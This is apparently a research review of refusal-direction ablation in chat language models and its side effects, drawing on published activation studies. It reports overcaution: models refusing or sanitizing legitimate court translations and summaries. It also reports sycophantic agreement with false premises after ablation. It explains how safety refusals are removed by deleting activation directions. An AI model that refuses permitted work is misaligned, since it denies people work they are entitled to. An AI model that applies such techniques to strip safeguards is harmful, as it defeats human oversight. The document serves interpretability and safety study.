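TruthfulQA is only partly a task that gives no reason to refuse. Arditi and colleagues point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that chat models often decline to discuss. A model may answer such questions cautiously without refusing them, and removing the refusal direction could also remove that caution. This would explain why scores fall on TruthfulQA but not on tests of school knowledge.

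Arditi and colleagues print one pair of answers from this test, which illustrates such a change. Both models are asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama-3 8B replies, "I think there may be some misconceptions here!" It then denies that the government is lying and offers ordinary explanations for the sightings. The ablated model begins "The eternal question!" and grants that there is no definitive proof, but then lists reasons why governments might not admit the truth, including national security and the fear of panic.

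Both answers have the same chatty tone, and both openings include an exclamation mark. The unmodified model corrects the user's premise, while the ablated model mostly goes along with it. However, the ablated Llama-3 70B corrected a user who wanted proof that the Earth is flat. That user's request for evidence put the false claim itself in question, whereas the UFO question takes its claim for granted. Ablation also lowered the 70B model's TruthfulQA score less than the 8B model's.

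The fall in accuracy might also occur because ablation makes the model favour familiar wording. Popular misconceptions are often phrased in familiar, fluent language, while correct answers tend to be plainer, so this preference alone would lead the model to choose more false answers without making it more likely to agree with people.

If that were so, ablated models should also predict ordinary web text better, because the familiar phrases come from there. The losses that Arditi and colleagues report show little sign of this. Ablation changed the loss on web text by less than 0.03 in every model, raising it in seven and lowering it in six. Yi 6B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell the most, but its loss on web text changed by only 0.002. Gemma 2B fits the idea better, with the second-largest fall in accuracy and the largest fall in loss on web text, but that loss fell by only 0.017.

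An average over web text could miss a preference that matters only when a model must choose between a saying and a correction. A more precise test would use an unrelated language model to rate how familiar the true and false answers to each question sound, then check whether the ablated model's accuracy falls only where the false answer sounds more familiar. If accuracy fell just as much where the two sounded equally familiar, phrasing would not be the cause. The UFO answer already seems to involve more than phrasing, because the ablated model lists several reasons that depend on the false premise, but this is only one answer.

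Arditi and colleagues also ran the benchmark without chat templates, following a public leaderboard's practice at the time. The scores therefore show which answers the models assigned high probability outside a conversation, and are only indirect evidence of what the Assistant would tell a user.

### Translating and summarizing court rulings

Some legitimate work sets off refusals. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court gives its staff language models for drafting translations and summaries, but the models sometimes decline to process descriptions of violence and sexual offenses in criminal rulings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 of the most severe passages in the court's public rulings. They turned these into 5,200 requests for translations and summaries in German, French, Italian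 and English, and ran each request three times.

Wuhrmann and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction in Llama 3.3 70B and compared the result with the unmodified model. Three other language models judged whether each output was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer about the sensitive content. The judges saw the passage and the output, but their instructions did not identify which model wrote the output. This is close to blind rating, which the 2024 completions lack. However, the judges were language models, the requests were legitimate, and the researchers did not check the verdicts against human experts.

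In this model, ablation eliminated refusals, which had averaged 6.8%, but reduced disclaimers in the framing text only from 7.9% to 5.1%, so about two thirds of them remained.

Prompting had nearly the opposite effect. When a system prompt told the unmodified Llama that it worked for the court and explicitly permitted sensitive content, disclaimers fell sharply and refusals only moderately. This comparison used 500 of the requests, once each, and Wuhrmann and colleagues say it needs a larger analysis. Refusal and disclaimer rates also diverged in other unmodified models. GPT-OSS 20B refused 7.0% of the translations and never added a disclaimer, whereas Gemma 4 31B refused 0.2% and added disclaimers to 26.5%. Warning and refusing seem to be separate behaviours, which would help explain why the reasoning models in the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues kept adding warnings after ablation.

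Wuhrmann and colleagues also looked for "sanitized" outputs, in which the model did the task but deliberately left out or softened explicit details. The share of summaries that were sanitized fell from 12.3% before ablation to 3.7% after. If the figures are right, ablation made the model blunter as well as more compliant, since leaving out details is a partial refusal.

The measurement is weak, however. Wuhrmann and colleagues report agreement between judges as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.98 for refusals and between 0.75 and 0.80 for disclaimers, but only 0.40 for sanitized summaries and 0.05 for sanitized translations. The comparison before and after ablation also relies on a single judge. Every summary leaves things out, so it is hard to tell sanitizing from ordinary shortening, and the unmodified and ablated models wrote summaries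 of different lengths. For these reasons, Wuhrmann and colleagues do not treat the result as one of their main measures. When they read outputs themselves, though, they found that the unmodified model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offense that the ablated one kept.

An IT practitioner at the court who tried the ablated model informally found it wordier. This agrees with the longer confessions in Fafuła's study, although one person's impression and a few extra words per sentence are weak evidence. Wordiness might also help explain the fall in sanitized summaries, because longer summaries have room for more details of every kind.

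The judges also scored the translations for accuracy and tone on a five-point scale, and the average score fell by no more than 0.09 after ablation. These passages offer many opportunities to add cruelty or relish, and the scores would probably have fallen further if the ablated model had done so regularly. The judges labeled moralizing comments too, which would have been a useful measure of register, but Wuhrmann and colleagues did not use those labels.

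### Whether crude editing is to blame

These side effects might come from clumsy editing, in which case a more careful edit would remove refusal and leave everything else alone. Makers of ablated models choose the direction in different ways. Some follow a rule of thumb and never check the result, while Arditi and colleagues compared many candidate directions and rejected those that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions.

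There is some support for this view. The publisher of Fafuła's ablated models also edited Qwen3.5-27B. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports that the edited model lost 5.75 points on TruthfulQA under one scoring rule and 6.87 under another. Most of the models that Arditi and colleagues edited lost less.

But the same model lost only 0.66 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. If clumsy editing had damaged the model in general, its MMLU score would probably have suffered too. Wuhrmann and colleagues' ablated Llama similarly lost 7.1 points on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on MMLU, even though their method searched for an edit that would disturb the model's other predictions as little as possible. Arditi and colleagues were also careful, yet TruthfulQA accuracy fell in all 13 of their models. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to remove its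 safety training lowered its TruthfulQA score, even though fine-tuning doesn't involve deleting a direction.

Careful editing may not prevent the losses because the checks don't test for them. Arditi and colleagues screened candidate directions on everyday instructions, such as rewriting a sentence, and compared only the predictions for the first token of the reply. A model could pass this check and still answer questions about conspiracy theories differently than it did before the edit.

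Crude editing therefore explains at most a small part of the TruthfulQA result. It remains a plausible explanation for the optimism in the stock predictions, because Fafuła tested only one publisher's edits. Repeating his experiment with carefully ablated versions of the same two models would show how much of the optimism comes from removing refusal. Deleting a random direction from each model would provide a control. If that raised optimism by a similar amount, the effect would have little to do with refusal.

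### A new character or a less cautious assistant

If ablation gave a model a new character, several traits should change together in ways that fit that character, and some do. Predicting that prices will rise, expressing less doubt and going along with a false premise could all belong to an agreeable, carefree assistant who doesn't want to spoil the mood. None of these changes requires ill will, and a malicious research director would have no particular reason to predict that Polish shares will rise.

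These changes also differ from emergent misalignment in how they vary with model size. Earlier research found larger models more susceptible to emergent misalignment, but among the 2024 models, the larger ones lost less on TruthfulQA. This trend may not continue, since the two newer models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, each lost about 7 points.

An agreeable character would still not explain Gemma's additional low-confidence answers or Qwen's longer horizons, and a model that had lost all its caution should have dropped its disclaimers along with its refusals. The evidence fits better with an assistant that has lost some of its caution and acquired a few unrelated quirks, which vary from model to model.

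*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) suggests a similar picture for models that developers have trained to help with everything, including harmful requests. It reports that most such models are sycophantic and have an incoherent character, and that some show emergent misalignment. The models tested included an ablated Qwen3.5, but the general findings don't show which of these faults it had. Adding training about the assistant's character reduced the problems, so they don't follow inevitably from a willingness to help. Ablation alone, however, would not correct a drift towards flattery.

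The published results can't fully separate agreeableness from optimism. Fafuła notes that his finding could reflect general positivity and that testing this would require tasks outside finance. Another test would be to have the user express a gloomy view of the company before asking for a stock prediction. An agreeable model would then predict more falls than the unmodified model does, while an optimistic one would keep predicting rises.

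## What activation experiments show about refusal and its wording

When an ablated model answers a harmful request, the answer doesn't show whether the model still detects that the request is harmful. Experiments on activations can test more directly what the refusal direction represents, whether a model has several such directions, and whether these directions also affect the wording of a refusal.

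### The direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues tested whether chat training creates the refusal direction. They took the direction from each of four chat models and ran the corresponding base models on harmful and harmless instructions. For each instruction, they computed the cosine similarity between the base model's activation and the chat model's direction. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones.

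The researchers conclude that base models already have this representation and that safety training repurposes it for refusal. If so, the direction probably didn't begin as part of the assistant's manner, which comes mostly from later training. Removing the direction could still change that manner, because chat training may have attached new behaviour to it.

The evidence from base models doesn't settle what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger, since a model has to detect when text is about violence or crime in order to continue it. It might instead represent the likelihood that a refusal comes next, since Kissane and colleagues found that some base models also refuse harmful requests.

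Experiments with adversarial suffixes, the near-gibberish strings that make a model comply, are ambiguous in the same way. Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The suffix lowered the similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while random text of the same length left it high. The direction may track refusal rather than harm, since the requests were as harmful as before. But the eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction now drew mainly on the suffix instead of the request, so the model may have had too little information from the harmful words to detect the harm.

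### Separating harm from refusal

The usual method of finding the direction mixes harm with refusal. It compares harmful requests, most of which the model refuses, with harmless requests, most of which it answers. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the exceptions, namely harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and looked at activations in two places, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template that follows it, just before the answer begins. For each activation h, they computed

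s = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average accepted harmless request)

A positive score s means the activation is closer to that of a typical refused harmful request. At the end of the request, harmful requests mostly scored above zero even when the model accepted them, and harmless ones scored below zero even when the model refused them. At the end of the template, the score instead tracked whether the model refused. The models therefore seem to represent harm first and the decision to refuse slightly later.

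Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. At that similarity, removing one direction leaves √(1 − 0.1²), or more than 99%, of the other's length. Ablating this refusal direction at any one layer would therefore hardly change the harmfulness direction.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94% and the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. To test whether the two directions do the same thing, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that recognizing a harmful request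 meant giving the agreeable answer rather than the one that resembles a refusal. The table shows the general pattern in Qwen2.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts towards "No" |
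| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

These results are good evidence that the directions differ, but they don't fully show that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgment of harm. On harmless requests, subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", so it evidently affects how readily the model uses agreeable words. On a harmful request, subtracting it might weaken the judgment of harm, making "No" more likely, but also make "Certainly" more likely as a word. If the second effect were stronger, it would hide the first. Neutral labels, such as "blue" for harmful and "green" for harmless, would avoid this problem.

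The separation is also less clean in some models. Zhao and colleagues used the score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, to detect harmful requests that the models had accepted. It detected 94% of them in Llama-2 but only 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. Many of the requests that Llama-3 and Qwen2 accepted therefore did not score as harmful. Some of these requests may have been mild.

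*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a comparison that supports this. If activations just before the answer reflected only refusal, the difference between refused and answered requests should be the same for harmful and harmless requests, but in Gemma 2 9B it wasn't. The direction computed by comparing refused and answered harmless requests had a similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual refusal direction, although some comparisons with a smaller test set gave higher values. The direction computed the same way from harmful requests had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. In this model, the usual direction seems to combine harm with refusal.

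When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harm score on those requests hardly changed, so the models still represented the requests as harmful while complying with them. If the same is true of ablated models, their friendly tone is not evidence that they represent dangerous requests as safe. Applying the same score to an ablated model would be a simple test.

### Several directions for one decision

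Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that each model has a single refusal direction. They define a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and deleting it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They searched for such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families and found whole regions of them.

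Each region is a cone, which consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are directions at right angles to one another and the λ's are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. In two dimensions, let b₁ be (1, 0) and b₂ be (0, 1). The cone then contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), since a negative share of b₂ could work against refusal. All the directions in such a cone control refusal.

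A model may have many refusal directions, yet deleting one is enough to stop most refusals. One possible explanation is that refusal depends on the total of several signals. Suppose that a model refuses when the total exceeds 10 and that three separate signals contribute 4 each (invented numbers). Deleting any one of them lowers the total from 12 to 8, and the model complies. Stopping refusals by deleting one direction therefore doesn't show that the model has only one.

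Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that directions at right angles can still affect each other. Deleting the first leaves the reading along the second unchanged at that layer, but later layers build on the altered activations, so the second reading can change there. They call directions representationally independent if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected, and they report several refusal directions that meet this condition. Similarly, ablating refusal at one layer would not change the reading along a politeness direction at right angles to it, but might weaken that reading at later layers. A low cosine similarity is therefore not enough to show that politeness and refusal are separate.

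The choice of direction also changes the side effects. In seven models, deleting the usual difference-of-averages direction lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 5.6 percentage points. Deleting a direction found by the new search was about as effective against refusal but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Careful editing can prevent more of this loss than one would expect from comparing published ablated models. But accuracy still fell in all seven models, so some of the caution that TruthfulQA rewards may depend on the same features as refusal.

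### Different reasons for refusing

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimates separate directions for 11 kinds of request that a model should not simply answer. Some concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Others are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a human being.

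In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for two different kinds of request typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated estimates for the same kind of request had similarities above 0.95, so the differences between kinds are not just noise. The safety and policy directions were the most alike, with a similarity of 0.92 between those for help with crime and hate speech. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found similar refusal directions across different kinds of risk. The safety and policy directions differed most from those for requests that the model can't fulfil or interpret.

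Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers describe this as a single shared control, which is plausible, but refusal rates can't be used to distinguish the directions once a model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, the four directions unrelated to safety made Gemma refuse between 47% and 71% of harmless requests, while the other seven made it refuse at least 96%. The researchers regard the four as slower versions of the same effect. Other models also showed exceptions. Even at full strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Qwen 7B refuse only about half of the test set.

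The wording of the refusals differed much more. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal from an elderly woman, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced a refusal stressing that the model is not a person. The direction for incomplete requests made it answer "I can't understand what you're saying", although the question was clear. This answer resembles the "incompetent refusals" that Kissane and colleagues found in a base model. The direction for help with crime produced a moral objection.

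The table shows results for Gemma on seven of the 11 kinds of request. The first column of figures gives each direction's similarity to one estimated from general safety requests. The next gives the most common style of refusal after the direction was added, as judged by a language model from 25 responses per direction. For the last column, the researchers took 47 requests of each kind that Gemma had originally refused and measured the share it still refused after they deleted a safety direction.

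| Kind of request | Similarity to general safety direction | Most common style of refusal | Refusals remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 0.23 | Cites the model's limits (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | Says the request is unclear (76%) | 34% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | Cites the model's limits (92%) | 45% |
| Exceeds the model's abilities | 0.30 | Cites the model's limits (100%) | 45% |
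| Professional advice | 0.51 | Cites harm or ethics (100%) | 6% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | Cites harm or ethics (72%) | 0% |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | Cites harm or ethics (88%) | 0% |

The styles were less distinct in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B than in Gemma. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often led these two models to cite harm or ethics, in 48% and 64% of cases respectively. The link between a direction and a particular style is therefore strong in Gemma but may not hold in other models.

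To explain why such different directions all cause refusal, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into features. For each kind of request, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused requests from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The researchers conclude that refusals share a core set of features, while other features supply the style and subject. The overlap may overstate that core, because 10 of the 11 lists used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison.

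### Refusals that survive ablation

The refusals that remain after ablation suggest that Gemma still writes as an assistant with limits. A model that declines a question about its childhood has to write as something that never had one. A base model continuing a forum thread would be unlikely to do this, since nearly everyone who writes on forums had a childhood. Declining an incomplete request is also typical of an assistant, which responds to the text as a message from someone who wants a particular result but hasn't given enough information. These refusals are weaker evidence against a malicious persona, which could also admit to being a machine.

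However, more than half of these refusals disappeared. If an ablated Gemma describes a childhood when asked about one, it has lost part of the assistant's usual description of itself. The rates alone don't show whether this happened, because the model might instead have given general advice without mentioning what it is.

The corresponding rates in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B ranged from 11% to 49%, but the researchers had chosen the requests because Gemma refused them, so the other two models may never have refused some of them. In another test in the paper, the researchers gave each model requests it had itself refused. Deleting a safety direction removed 96% of Gemma's refusals on safety and policy, but only 25% of its refusals of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or impossible, or that treated it as human. In Qwen 7B, the deletion removed 92% and 76%, so Qwen kept a much smaller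 share of the refusals that stated its limits.

The results also depend on which requests the researchers used to estimate the direction. A direction estimated from a different set of safety requests removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals overall. Two ablated copies of the same model could therefore refuse at different rates, even if both makers tried to remove the refusal direction.

### Changing the vocabulary of a refusal

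Khindkar and Povarova tested whether a direction can change how a model refuses without stopping the refusal. They asked Gemma 2 9B questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The model usually declines these by describing itself as a language model or by calling the information confidential. The researchers then added a harmful-content direction, computed like the usual refusal direction from the difference between harmful and ordinary requests.

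Adding more of the direction raised the rate of safety vocabulary from 2.55 matches per 100 tokens to 3.95, 7.11, 9.50 and finally 10.37. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, in coherent answers of about the same length. For example, when asked for its safety guidelines, it had originally introduced itself as Gemma, an AI assistant. With the direction added, it said it could not provide anything "that could be used to harm others".

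Random directions of the same size produced rates between 1.13 and 2.16, so the increase was not a general effect of disturbing the activations. The experiment used only ten questions, but at the highest strength all ten answers contained safety vocabulary, compared with five before the change. One unusual answer had inflated the original average, and the median rose more sharply, from 1.02 to 11.32. However, the vocabulary list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of danger. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from the same family, the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37.

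The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. Adding the direction from questions about the model to harmful requests raised the rate of self-description from 0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction gave a rate of 0.22. The harmful-content direction seems to encode both the type of request and the wording of the refusal, whereas the direction from questions about the model mostly encodes the type of request. The researchers suggest that later computation produces the wording in that case.

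They also removed groups of features instead of adding directions. Removing features related to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused all the questions about itself. Removing features related to self-reference reduced refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, but refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. Removing random features changed neither rate.

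Some of the lost refusals became deflections, in which the model changes the subject or its framing without openly declining. Before the removal, a judge classed 13 of 20 answers to questions about the model as formal refusals and seven as deflections. Afterwards, eight were formal refusals, ten were deflections and two were neither. The model therefore revealed little more than before, even though it often stopped saying that it couldn't answer. The ablated Qwen 72B that refused and then complied may likewise have kept one part of a refusal without the rest.

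When the researchers removed harm-related features at a later layer, three of 20 answers to harmful requests became deflections and two became neither refusals nor deflections. Some answers replaced "I cannot" with third-person warnings such as "This is a dangerous request", which still identify the harm but no longer refer to the assistant. With so few answers, this is only tentative evidence that removing refusal features can weaken the assistant's first-person voice.

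All of these experiments measure the register of refusals, and the register of harmful answers may be different. Still, they suggest that if the harmful-content direction supplies words about danger, deleting it should make warnings rarer in the answers that an ablated model writes. Wuhrmann and colleagues' court translations and summaries fit this prediction, since ablation made disclaimers somewhat rarer in them. Most disclaimers remained, though, so the model must have had other sources for that vocabulary.

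### What an intact voice can show

If an ablated model answers harmful requests in an ordinary assistant's voice, that alone does not show that refusal is a separate control that one can switch off without changing anything else. At least two other arrangements would also leave the voice intact.

In the simplest account, a single mechanism controls whether the model refuses, whatever the reason, and the rest of the model determines the manner of the response. In a second account, refusals share a core of features, and other features supply the reason and wording for each kind of refusal. Deleting a safety direction would then remove much of the core and some of the safety wording, but little of the manner that the model uses elsewhere. In a third account, the direction is an upstream signal that a request is dangerous. Without this signal, the refusal mechanism still works but nothing triggers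 it, so the assistant answers as it would answer any harmless question.

These accounts differ in what else they predict.

| What one observes | One control | Shared core with style features | Upstream harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of harmful answers | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Judgment of the request when asked about it | Still harmful | Still harmful | No longer harmful |
| Refusals for reasons other than harm | Disappear | Some remain | Remain |
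| Warnings in harmful answers | Remain | Become rarer | Mostly disappear |
| Reason given after adding the direction to a harmless request | Any | One typical of that direction | Danger |

If the assistant's voice stays the same after ablation, that doesn't favor any of the three accounts, because it is equally likely under each. But it is evidence against the idea that the refusal direction encodes the assistant's whole manner. A changed voice would be just as hard to interpret, because ablation might alter the tone by disturbing a nearby feature even if refusal and tone were controlled separately.

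The refusals unrelated to harm are more informative. Gemma lost some of them and kept others, as the shared-core account predicts. It should have lost them all if one control governed every refusal, and kept them all if the direction were purely a harm signal. Qwen 7B lost about three quarters of them, so it is closer to having one control. The disclaimers that survived in the court summaries are evidence against a harm signal only if the model adds disclaimers because it recognizes harm, and some may just be a convention of legal writing.

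There is less evidence that the model can still judge harm. After ablation, Llama-3 8B still sorted harmful requests from harmless ones when Arditi and colleagues asked which it should accept. That is hard to explain if the model had lost its harm signal. But it could have learned which topics to list as forbidden without detecting harm in a request it was answering, and its explanations made little sense.

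Adding the direction gives a more mixed result. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B and asked for a list of verbs, the model refused, saying the list would be "illegal and unethical". Either a false signal of danger or safety wording attached to the direction would explain this absurd reason. A plain switch might also explain it, if a model that has begun to refuse goes on to give the reason that most often follows. In Gemma 2 9B, at least, directions for other kinds of request produced other reasons, and this finding best fits the shared-core account.

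No single model has gone through all of these tests, and Gemma and Qwen differ on one of them. A fair comparison would use one ablated model and the same set of requests for every test. Researchers would ask the model to label each request with neutral words, count the warnings in its answers, and check how it responds to requests that are incomplete or that treat it as human.
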